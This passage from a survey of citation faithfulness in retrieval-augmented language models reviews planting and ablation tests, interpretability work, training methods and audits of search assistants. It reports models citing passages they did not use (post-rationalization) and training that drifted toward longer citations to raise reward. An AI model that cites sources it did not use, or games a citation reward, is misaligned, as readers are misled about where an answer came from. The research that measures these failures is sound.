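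For example, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and cited two passages. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

| Where the phrase was planted | Planted document cited | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 116 of 936 | 12% |
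| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 273 of 476 | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 290 of 525 | 55% |

These counts leave out cases in which the original phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

The summary of the preprint *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The 57% is the rate at which a planted phrase attracted a citation, in the type of document where this happened most. In the *Rocky* example, the two original citations may have been faithful. The preprint also acknowledges an untested assumption, that the added text does not change how the model arrives at its answer.

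Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and found much lower rates. They planted four words from the model's sentence in a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited. The citation moved to that passage for 14.0% of sentences on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, which all draw on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set of web texts. Part of the gap between the two studies may be due to their prompt, which allowed exactly one citation per sentence. The altered passage therefore had to replace the original citation, whereas Command R+ could cite both.

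They also added a control without the planted words, which shows how misleading a raw count can be. When they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the new answer cited that passage at least once in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 100% without the planted words.

In one example, the model cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman episode, the model cited the plot summary instead. Khan and Bhuyan point out that this citation could be legitimate, because the prompt told the model to answer from the passages and one of them did contain the planted words. The model could also have learned the answer from the Ledger article and then chosen its citation by matching words. The test is good evidence that citations follow wording, but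 it doesn't establish that the answers came from memory.

The same study tested three search agents that other groups had trained from this Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and the experiment would probably have detected a difference of seven percentage points.

### Changing the fact in the source

A more direct test is to change the fact itself. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a number, usually a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. A model that reports the false number must have taken it from the passages, while a model that repeats the original is probably relying on memory.

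On ASQA questions, the share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% for one with 14 billion, and was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The four largest of the six models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

The rates depend on how large the change is. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when a date was moved by two to five years and 17.6% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. A model might read an absurd date and reject it, which is different from ignoring the passage. In about a quarter of cases, this model's answer included both the false date and the one from its memory, and noted that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. An earlier version of their test mistakenly left the true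 date in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the rates.

The results are fairly reassuring for someone who needs answers to follow the documents. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, and in 191 of those cases it still followed the altered text. But the test relies on making the source contradict the model's memory. Normally the two agree, and in that case the test cannot show which one the model used.

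Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models separated the two kinds of claim no better than chance, and they take this as confirmation that checking for support cannot detect unfaithful citations. The experiment is weak evidence for this because the altered passages no longer contained the date the model remembered. A passage cited for a remembered date therefore did not support it, and a good entailment model should have detected that. The argument that the scorer's input is the same whether or not the model used the source is sound, but it applies only to citations that support their claims.

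### Removing parts of the context

Both of these tests alter the sources and look for a change in the output. Context ablation removes parts of the context and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, built the best-known version, which works on an answer the model has already written:

1. Split the context into *d* sources, usually sentences.
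2. Make a set of shortened contexts, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each shortened context, calculate the probability that the model would write the same answer.
4. Convert the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The weight on each sentence is its attribution score.

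For an answer *R* to a question *Q*, let *v*ᵢ be 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is not:

```
f(v) = P(R | sentences with v_i = 1, Q)

g(v) = ln( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) )

g(v) ≈ b + w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + ... + w_d·v_d
```

The fitting method, LASSO, minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

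Suppose a model answers that Tower Bridge opened in 1894. Sentence A in its context gives the opening date, B says that construction began in 1886 and took eight years, and C describes the paint. The probabilities here are invented:

| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.953 | 3 |
| A and C | 0.881 | 2 |
| B and C | 0.269 | −1 |
| C | 0.119 | −2 |

Without the penalty, the weights that fit these four rows are 4 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, with *b* = −2, so the answer depended mostly on A. If the model had already known the date, the probability might have stayed near 0.95 in every row, and all three weights would be close to zero. Citing A would then still be correct but not faithful.

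ContextCite can also use ablation to trace a false claim to the sentence that the model misread. A search for support may find nothing, because no source backs the claim.

In a real example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 shortened contexts were enough to analyse a context of 98 sentences, and two sentences accounted for most of the effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say this takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, though the runs can happen in parallel and be reused for every statement in the answer. The number of runs needed grows roughly with *k* log *d*, where *k* is the number of sentences that matter and *d* is the number in the context, so a longer context adds few runs. But the model has to read about half of the context in each run. For a context of 128,000 tokens, 32 runs would process about two million tokens. The method's accuracy at that length is uncertain,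 because the researchers tested contexts that fit within about 8,000 tokens.

Long contexts often repeat the same fact, which causes another problem. If ten sentences give the opening date, a random half of the context will omit all ten only about once in 1,024 tries. Over 32 runs, the answer will probably stay likely throughout, as it would if the model had remembered it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information. The method can also miss indirect dependence. In the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source may barely change the second sentence's probability.

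Abbas and colleagues tried ContextCite on claims from Qwen2.5-7B that their date test had already sorted into remembered claims and others. It scored 0.507 at telling the two groups apart, where 0.5 is chance, although only 35 of the claims came from memory. They argue that removing a passage measures how much it contributes to a claim's probability, not where the claim came from.

Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the context worked better, averaging 0.79 across six models, but at best only 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. The comparison mainly detects which facts a model has memorized, and a model can still take a memorized fact from the page. SelfCite, a training method, uses ablation as a reward.

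### Looking inside the model

Tang and colleagues found that citing correlates with the activity of retrieval heads, but a correlation can't show what causes a citation. Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to test for causes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one of the same form. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

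They then copied internal activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers, from one run into the other. After each change, they measured whether the model had become more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

One important location was the word "Uganda" in the question, where swapping the activations was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model marks a name in the question when the same name appears in the document, and that this mark influences whether the model cites the document. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that separate, parallel processes may determine what the model answers and whether it cites.

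The evidence for name matching is good, but the design favours that result. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was one of the main differences between the two runs. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would be a harder test of whether a name alone triggers a citation. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so parallel processes remain a hypothesis.

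The researchers could control citing by adjusting the parts of the model they had identified. Amplifying these parts restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones. But the effect barely carried over to HotpotQA, where the model had to cite all the necessary documents and no others, and the share of fully correct citations rose from 0.1% to 2.4% over 6,808 questions. The scoring missed some citations in other formats, such as "from Document 1", but there is still a wide gap between short questions with one document and realistic use. The study also tested only one small model.

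**Attribution from hidden states** compares the model's internal activations for words in the answer with those for words in the documents, and selects the most similar passages as sources. Hirsch and colleagues tested whether it could find support for facts that a reader selects, using an entailment model to check the extracts. In summaries of news articles, the method's extracts supported 18.0% of the facts, compared with 62.5% for extracts chosen by prompting a language model. For long answers to questions, the figures were 19.0% and 65.1%. The method did better when it searched short extracts chosen in advance, but still worse than prompting. These scores measure support, so they don't rule out that hidden states contain information about use. But similar activations aren't evidence of use, since a model can represent two passages in similar ways without one having influenced the other.

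### Is a supporting source enough?

A source that supports a claim is arguably useful however the model arrived at the claim. RARR finds its sources after the text is written, and Wallat and colleagues classify all such citations as unfaithful by design, but a reader can still use them to check a date. If the model recalls a fact and a page then confirms it, the fact may even be better supported than if the model had copied it from that page, unless the model learned it from the same page in training.

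The reply is convincing for readers who open the source and can judge what it says. It is weaker when a model starts from an answer and looks for agreement, because the model may pass over a retrieved document that disagrees. The reader then sees one supporting source and no sign of the conflict. Wallat and colleagues are also concerned about legal and medical documents, which many readers can't easily assess. Those readers may trust an answer because it seems to come from a reputable source, which is reasonable only if the source shaped the answer.

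In their preprint, Wallat and colleagues say that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out. Leaving it out would deprive readers of a source they could check. A label such as "from memory, confirmed by [1]" would keep the source and show that the answer did not come from it, but current detectors are not accurate enough to apply such labels reliably.

### Building the answer from tracked steps

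Another option is to record the sources as the system writes. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) has a language model first write a short program for each sentence of the answer. The program names the source sentences and the operations to apply to them, which can be paraphrasing, shortening, merging or copying. A language model then carries out each operation. If a step merges sentences 2 and 101, the result automatically cites both.

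With GPT-4o, this improved citation scores over ALCE's method of citing while writing. Citation F1 for whole documents rose from 62.7 to 87.1 on ASQA and from 55.4 to 94.4 on LFQA, a set of questions with long answers. Every sentence had a citation, whereas ALCE's method left 26% of sentences uncited on ASQA and 40% on LFQA. But the answers matched the reference answers less well, with scores falling from 44.0 to 41.0 on ASQA and from 39.4 to 32.3 on LFQA.

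The program records which sentences went into each step, which ordinary inline citations don't do, but it does not guarantee faithfulness. The model that merges two sentences can add something from memory, which is why Wan and colleagues also check that the result of each step follows from its inputs. The model that writes the program could also post-rationalize, arriving at an answer from memory and then picking sentences that fit.

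Wan and colleagues also apply the method to finished answers, by asking for a program that would reproduce them. On LFQA, the sentences it selected had an F1 of 46.7 against those marked by people, compared with 13.1 for a direct prompt. They describe this as identifying the sources that contributed to the text. However, a program written afterwards only shows how someone could have derived the answer from those sentences, and the actual author may have worked differently.

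## Training models to cite

All of ALCE's systems prompt an existing model. To train a model to cite, developers need many answers with correct citations, which take people a long time to write, especially for long documents. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a main challenge. Later work has mostly avoided the problem by having models write the examples or by automatically scoring a model's own attempts.

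### Examples written by a model

Zhang and colleagues used GLM-4, a large Chinese model, to produce the training data for LongCite. Their pipeline starts with a long document and has four stages:

1. GLM-4 writes a question about the document, then answers it with the whole document in view.
2. The pipeline cuts the document into chunks of 128 tokens and uses each sentence of the answer to search for matching chunks. GLM-4 receives all the matches together, divides the answer into statements and adds citations to chunks.
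3. A chunk may start or end mid-sentence, so the pipeline joins each cited chunk to its neighbours. GLM-4 then selects the sentences that support the statement, or reports that there are none.
4. The pipeline discards any example in which fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation, since GLM-4 may have written that answer from memory.

This turned 50,000 documents into 44,600 examples. Zhang and colleagues mixed these with 76,000 general training examples and trained Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B on the mix to produce LongCite-8B and LongCite-9B.

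On LongBench-Cite, with GPT-4o as the judge, LongCite-8B had a citation F1 of 72.0 and LongCite-9B had 69.2, while GPT-4o itself had 65.6. LongCite-8B's citations averaged 85 tokens, compared with 220 for GPT-4o's. Both LongCite models also beat the 65.8 scored by the pipeline that made their training data.

A pipeline's score does not reliably predict how well a model will learn from its output. A simpler pipeline that searched for single sentences instead of chunks scored 62.8, close to the full version's score. But a version of LongCite-9B trained on the simpler pipeline's data had an F1 of 50.1 on LongBench-Chat, compared with 63.6 for the original. Zhang and colleagues think scattered sentence numbers are harder to learn than continuous spans.

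Training with citations also seemed to improve the answers. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the same two base models on the same questions and answers with the citations removed. GPT-4o scored LongCite-8B at 71.7 for correctness, against 67.6 for its counterpart, and LongCite-9B at 70.4, against 65.6. The paper's text gives gains of 16% and 28%, but in its table those figures are for government reports alone. When the researchers compared answers by hand, they found that the model trained with citations invented less and used more of the document.

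This benefit may depend on the training data. Yu and colleagues trained a model on a different set of synthetic examples and found that its answers were less correct when the examples included citations. The comparison with models that lack this training is also unsettled. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the standard Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 52.1 for correctness when it had to cite, but a later study reports a score of 71.7 on the same benchmark, slightly above LongCite-8B.

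### Rewards from ALCE's own scorer

A model can also learn from scores for its own attempts. Chengyu Huang and colleagues did this with LLaMA-2-7B, a small model that rarely cited anything when prompted. They first trained it on cited answers that ChatGPT had written to questions from ALCE's three datasets, so that it could produce citations worth scoring. They then rewarded it using ALCE's own scoring functions:

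```
correctness:  +0.2 for each expected point in the answer, −0.2 for each missing one
recall:       +0.2 for each sentence its citations support, −0.2 for each other one
precision:    +0.2 for each relevant citation, −0.2 for each irrelevant one
```

The researchers used these rewards in two stages. In the first, rejection sampling, the model builds answers sentence by sentence. At each step, it writes two continuations of each partial answer, and the program keeps the eight with the highest total reward. The model then trains on the best finished answer. The second stage, reinforcement learning, adjusts the model directly to earn more reward. Each reward applies to a particular place in the text, such as the closing bracket of a citation, so the training signal identifies which citation was bad. For comparison, the researchers trained a version that received a single total score per answer.

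The table gives citation F1, calculated from the paper's recall and precision figures.

| LLaMA-2-7B | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 14.7 | 11.0 | 7.6 |
| Trained on ChatGPT's answers | 71.2 | 47.6 | 18.8 |
| Then rewarded with one score per answer | 72.0 | 53.0 | 17.4 |
| Then rewarded for each sentence and citation | 77.1 | 60.5 | 19.8 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating ChatGPT. After further training with the detailed rewards, the small model outperformed ChatGPT, which scored 72.8, 49.2 and 19.0 on the same questions.

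The three rewards also conflict. In a separate test that used only rejection sampling, rewarding correctness alone cut citation recall on ASQA from 77.7 to 49.5. Rewarding citations alone raised ASQA recall from 77.7 to 79.4 but lowered the correctness score on QAMPARI from 17.5 to 12.6.

Chengyu Huang and colleagues also read 30 answers from the final model. They attributed 63% of the citation errors to misread passages, 32% to irrelevant citations, and 5% to mixed-up passage numbers. Some of the irrelevant citations appeared when none of the passages could answer the question, and the model answered from memory but still cited a passage.

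### A reward from removing the source

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, replaced the outside scorer with the model's own probabilities. Their method uses context ablation, as ContextCite does, but tests only the sentences that the model has cited. For a statement *r*, a context *C* and a set of cited sentences *E*, the reward is

```
drop   = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)
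hold   = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

reward = drop + hold
       = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)
```

The first part is large if removing the cited sentences makes the statement much less likely, which suggests that they are necessary. The second is large if the statement stays likely when the model sees only those sentences, which suggests that they are sufficient.

Suppose a model states when Tower Bridge opened and cites the sentence that gives the date. If the statement has a probability of 0.8 with that sentence alone and 0.1 without it, the reward is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. If the model instead cites a sentence about the bridge's paint, the probabilities might be 0.1 with that sentence alone and 0.9 without it, for a reward of about −2.2.

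As with ContextCite, repeated facts and facts the model already knows weaken the signal. If two sentences give the date, citing only one earns a reward near zero, while citing both earns a high reward, even though one would be enough for a reader.

The simplest way to use the reward is to sample ten sets of citations for each statement and keep the best, which leaves the answer unchanged. To avoid this extra work each time, Chuang and colleagues also used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. The worse output had the model's original citations, and the better one had those with the highest reward. They started from LongCite-8B and used 2,000 documents and questions from its training set. GPT-4o judged the results on LongBench-Cite:

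| Method | Citation F1 | Average citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B, as rerun for this study | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Best of ten | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Preference training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Preference training, then best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |

The highest-reward citations tended to be slightly longer, so a model could learn simply to write longer citations. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the worse citations when those were shorter. Training with this step raised F1 on HotpotQA from 64.1 to 71.5. Without it, F1 fell to 60.5 and citations grew to 153 tokens. The problem returned with more training data, and at 8,000 examples citations averaged 195 tokens and F1 was back to 64.4.

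Chuang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B without LongCite's citations. They used citations chosen by ContextCite instead and then applied their own method, which brought F1 to 71.5, close to the 72.0 that Zhang and colleagues reported for LongCite-8B. However, the model's answers were less correct than LongCite-8B's.

The reward is meant to favour sources the model used, but GPT-4o judged only whether the cited sources supported the claims, so the gain in F1 doesn't show that the citations became more faithful. Planting a phrase in the wrong document, before and after training, would test this more directly.

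### Finding the evidence before writing

Other systems train the model to produce an intermediate step, which makes it settle on its evidence before it answers.

**Quotations.** FRONT, from *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), first copies useful quotations from the passages, each with its passage number, and then writes the answer. The training data is nearly 8,000 cited answers by ChatGPT to questions from Google users. A classifier trained on human judgments of citations removed poorly supported answers. A second stage uses preference training to keep the answer consistent with the quotations. Each example pairs the same quotations with a good answer and a poor one from a weaker model.

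With LLaMA-2-7B, ordinary training on ChatGPT's answers gave a citation F1 of 65.6 on ASQA and 41.2 on ELI5. Adding the quotations raised these scores to 67.4 and 46.2, and the preference stage raised them more, to 73.6 and 56.9. Lei Huang and colleagues did not test preference training without quotations, so it is unclear how much the quotations matter to the final result.

The quotations could still help readers check an answer if they are real. Human raters judged 94% of them authentic on ASQA but only 86% on QAMPARI. The rest were invented or had the wrong passage number.

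In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) trained a model to plan its answer as a list of questions, one for each sentence. In one version, the model writes the questions itself. In the other, it copies the questions it will answer from a set that a separate model generated beforehand for each passage. To create the training data, the researchers used an entailment model to add citations to existing answers, citing the passage most likely to imply each sentence.

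One study tested the effect of planning on AQuAMuSe, a dataset of search questions with answers drawn from Wikipedia. An entailment model found that the cited passages supported 72.6% of cited sentences without a plan, 74.2% when the plan consisted of questions the model wrote, and 74.4% when it consisted of copied questions. Human raters found a larger difference, judging 46.9% of cited sentences fully supported without a plan, 49.4% with written questions and 58.3% with copied ones. The automatic measure may have missed much of the benefit of copying, though the human check covered only 50 answers per system.

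**Maps.** The method in *CAGE* for mapping claims to documents trains one model to draw the map and another to write from it. GPT-5.5 produced and checked the training examples. The second model can be replaced by a commercial one without further training, which makes it possible to compare the same model with and without a map:

| Dataset | Writer | Answer score, without → with map | Citation F1, without → with map |
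|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | GPT-5.5 | 66.2 → 61.4 | 70.7 → 92.3 |
| ASQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 → 65.3 | 73.2 → 94.5 |
| ExpertQA | GPT-5.5 | 46.7 → 32.9 | 49.8 → 89.2 |
| ExpertQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7 → 36.7 | 53.8 → 90.9 |

These figures come from a test that lets models decline to answer, so they are not comparable with ordinary ALCE scores.

The map made citations much better but answers worse. Answers suffered partly because the writer works only from what the map includes, and the map lost supporting evidence in about 15% of cases. Another reason may be that the map stops the model from using its own knowledge. The share of individual facts in GPT-5.5's ASQA answers that had no support in the five retrieved passages fell from 38% without a map to 7% with one. Some of the removed facts were probably correct.

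The links between points and documents matter, as does the selection of documents. Removing the links but keeping the selected documents lowered a small Qwen model's overall score on ASQA from 69.9 to 52.6.

### Giving the citation marker a meaning

To a language model, a marker such as [2] is just a few characters that mean something different in every prompt. Yu and colleagues argue that this causes models to cite the wrong document or even one that doesn't exist. Their system, C2-Cite, changes how the model represents markers in three ways:

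- Each marker becomes a single token. Models represent every token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and C2-Cite gives marker *i* the average of the embeddings in document *i*.
- When the model writes, a small classifier first decides whether the next token should be a word or a citation. If it should be a citation, the model compares its current internal state with the documents' averages and picks the best match.
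- Training encourages the model to pay attention to recent citations as it writes the words that follow.

If **c**ᵢ is the average for document *i* and **z** is the model's state after a learned transformation, the probability of citing document *i* is

```
P(cite i) = exp(c_i · z) / sum over all documents j of exp(c_j · z)
```

The model can cite only documents it has been given, so it cannot invent a number. But an average ignores word order, and two passages on the same subject may have very similar averages. The method could therefore struggle to distinguish a passage with the right date from a similar one with the wrong date.

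The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with and without these changes on the same synthetic data. The changes raised citation F1 from 47.1 to 75.3 on ASQA, from 25.8 to 54.8 on ELI5 and from 25.6 to 29.6 on QAMPARI. When they restored ordinary embeddings for the markers and kept the other changes, F1 on ASQA fell to 48.8, so nearly all the gain there depended on the averages.

### ALCE scores from 2023 to 2026

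Each cell gives correctness, then citation F1, using ALCE's measures and entailment model. The first system's citation F1 on QAMPARI is missing.

| Year | System | Base model | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | VANILLA prompt | ChatGPT | 40.4 / 73.0 | 12.0 / 50.5 | 20.8 / – |
| 2024 | VANILLA prompt | LLaMA-2 7B | 24.3 / 17.6 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 12.6 / 6.2 |
| 2024 | Question plan | LongT5 3B | 33.8 / 77.8 | 5.2 / 60.9 | 12.9 / 10.8 |
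| 2024 | Detailed rewards | LLaMA-2 7B | 40.1 / 77.1 | 11.5 / 60.5 | 16.7 / 19.8 |
| 2024 | FRONT | LLaMA-2 7B | 40.8 / 73.6 | 9.2 / 56.9 | 11.5 / 24.8 |
| 2024 | FRONT | LLaMA-2 13B | 41.5 / 76.0 | 9.3 / 59.8 | 11.9 / 25.1 |
| 2026 | VANILLA prompt | Llama 3 8B | 38.6 / 57.9 | 9.2 / 34.3 | 18.6 / 14.3 |
| 2026 | FRONT | Llama 3 8B | 42.8 / 72.0 | 9.8 / 51.2 | 9.5 / 27.6 |
| 2026 | C2-Cite++ | Llama 3 8B | 48.8 / 75.3 | 10.7 / 54.8 | 13.8 / 29.6 |

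C2-Cite++ is C2-Cite trained on the highest-quality version of its data.

After training, small models that had cited badly cited at least as well as the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Later progress is hard to see. On ASQA and ELI5, the highest citation scores in the table are from 2024, and FRONT did worse with Llama 3 8B than with the older LLaMA-2 7B. A different team ran the Llama 3 test, so details of training may matter as much as the method or the base model. Meanwhile, prompted models improved too. In Qian and colleagues' tests, small models without this training roughly matched ChatGPT on ASQA, though not on ELI5.

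Small differences between rows mean little because the setups differed. Chengyu Huang and colleagues used their own selection of test questions and trained on the same three datasets they tested on. FRONT and the question planner were trained on other questions. The planner also received ten passages, while most other systems received five.

Correctness has improved much less than citation. The question planner has the best citation scores on ASQA and ELI5, but its correctness score on ELI5 is less than half of ChatGPT's. On QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, Llama 3 8B scored 9.5 for correctness with FRONT and 18.6 with a plain prompt. Lei Huang and colleagues had seen similarly low scores with LLaMA-2, and suggest that their training answers, which are ordinary prose, are too different from lists.

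### Other judges and other subjects

A higher score is weaker evidence of improvement when the same scorer guided the system, as RERANK's inflated gain on ASQA showed. Among the training methods, this risk is greatest for the detailed rewards, because they use ALCE's scoring functions and entailment model.

Chengyu Huang and colleagues tested their model on a new dataset, ExpertQA. The share of sentences that their citations supported rose from 51.3% after imitating ChatGPT to 66.1% after training with rewards, so the skill carried over to new subjects. But these figures come from an automatic measure very close to the reward. The share of claims that are factual hardly changed (83.5% to 83.8%), but this measures truth rather than support, so it neither confirms nor refutes the gain in citation quality. Human ratings of the citations would be more informative, but the paper's only manual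 check, of 30 answers, looked at types of error.

The evidence for the question planner is better. An entailment model chose the citations used to train the planner, but people judged the results. On 100 questions from ASQA and ELI5, raters found that the cited passages fully supported 88.1% of the planner's sentences with citations, compared with 76.5% of ChatGPT's and 44.0% of Vicuna-13B's. Fierro and colleagues had not trained the planner on either dataset.

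SelfCite's reward also differs from its test, because the reward comes from the model's own probabilities and GPT-4o judges the test. Longer citations explain at most part of the gain. With a stricter length limit, choosing the best of ten candidate citations still raised F1 on HotpotQA from 64.1 to 66.4, while the average citation stayed about 84 tokens long.

LongCite shows that a gain can carry over to one judge and disappear with another. On LongBench-Chat, three judges compared the trained models with GLM-4, the model that had written their training data:

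| Judge | GLM-4 | LongCite-8B | LongCite-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 60.2 | 82.6 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.1 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| ALCE's scorer | 30.8 | 42.0 | 47.1 |

All three judges rated both trained models well above GLM-4. But LongCite-8B no longer outperformed GPT-4o in Xu and colleagues' evaluation, which used a different task and different scoring rules.

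## Citations in deployed products and their effect on readers

Most of the experiments so far gave a model a fixed set of documents. A search assistant or research agent finds its own sources on the open web, where a citation can go wrong in more ways. The link may be invented, or the page may have since disappeared or may not support the claim. Some claims have no citation. Software can easily find broken links, but checking whether a page supports a claim requires reading it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that even a supportive source may be inadequate for what the reader plans to do with the answer.

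### The 2023 audit

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) sent 1,450 queries to each of four search assistants in February and March 2023. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four crowdworkers judged the answers with the "according to" test and rated how useful each answer seemed.

| System | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence | Usefulness, out of 5 |
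|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat often gave no citations, which pulls down the average for sentences. The other three systems average 65%.

One answer cites a NASA page for the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first direct image of an exoplanet. The page reports only that Webb had confirmed its own first exoplanet. Someone who needs to ask about the telescope is unlikely to notice the discrepancy.

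The raters found YouChat's answers the most useful and Bing Chat's the least useful, even though YouChat had the worst citations and Bing Chat the most accurate. Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, but among these four, how useful an answer seemed did not indicate how good its citations were. Liu and colleagues suggest that Bing Chat's citations were accurate because it copied closely from its sources, even when they were irrelevant to the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

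### Search assistants in 2025 and 2026

Google's AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that appear above the search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in spring 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. They split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each with its cited pages. The pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. They conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, though some of the claims in the latter group may be supported by text that the researchers' software could not retrieve.

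Source quality and support were largely independent, so citing more reputable sites would not by itself fix the problem.

The results look much worse in a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the *New York Times*, using 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. Search Engine Land reports that accuracy rose from 85% in October to 91% in February, after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, according to The Decoder, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Together, these figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

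The Miami Herald describes two of the pages linked for a question about the opening of the Bob Marley Museum. One was a travel blog with inexact information, and the other was a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987.

Oumi's finding that about half of overviews contain some unsupported fact is compatible with the 11% rate of unsupported claims reported by Haofei Xu and colleagues, because Oumi counted whole answers and they counted single claims. Their totals imply roughly 13 claims per overview, so at 11% an average overview would contain one or two unsupported claims.

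For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had at least one significant problem in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants. The EBU attributes this largely to poor sourcing.

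The 31% figure combines missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so it isn't comparable with a rate of unsupported claims. A companion BBC/EBU toolkit lists invented links separately from inaccurate attributions.

News citations can also mislead readers about who published an article, and a test of support would miss this because the cited page can still support every word of the answer. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) tested eight search tools by giving them excerpts from 200 news articles and asking for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools invented some links and sometimes cited copied or syndicated versions of articles instead of the originals.

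In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an automatic pipeline called SourceCheckup to test seven models on 800 medical questions, covering 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support in the sources, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

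An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), explains the scoring. A statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, even one cited for something else, so a test of inline citations would be stricter. GPT-4 judged the support, and it agreed with the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 statement-source pairs.

The SourceCheckup figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in particular answers. Answers in a sample from the 2024 version averaged about five statements. If 30% of statements lacked support at random, only about 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but slightly more than half were. A reader who finds one bad citation therefore has good reason to check the others in the same answer.

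### Research agents

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search assistants and deep research agents on 303 questions, with results as of August 2025. GPT-5 judged whether the sources supported each statement. The table shows the five research agents, and its middle column leaves out statements GPT-5 judged irrelevant to the question.

| Research agent | Statements that no listed source supports | Citations that support their statement |
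|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% |

(The paper's text gives Gemini's citation figure as 40.3%.)

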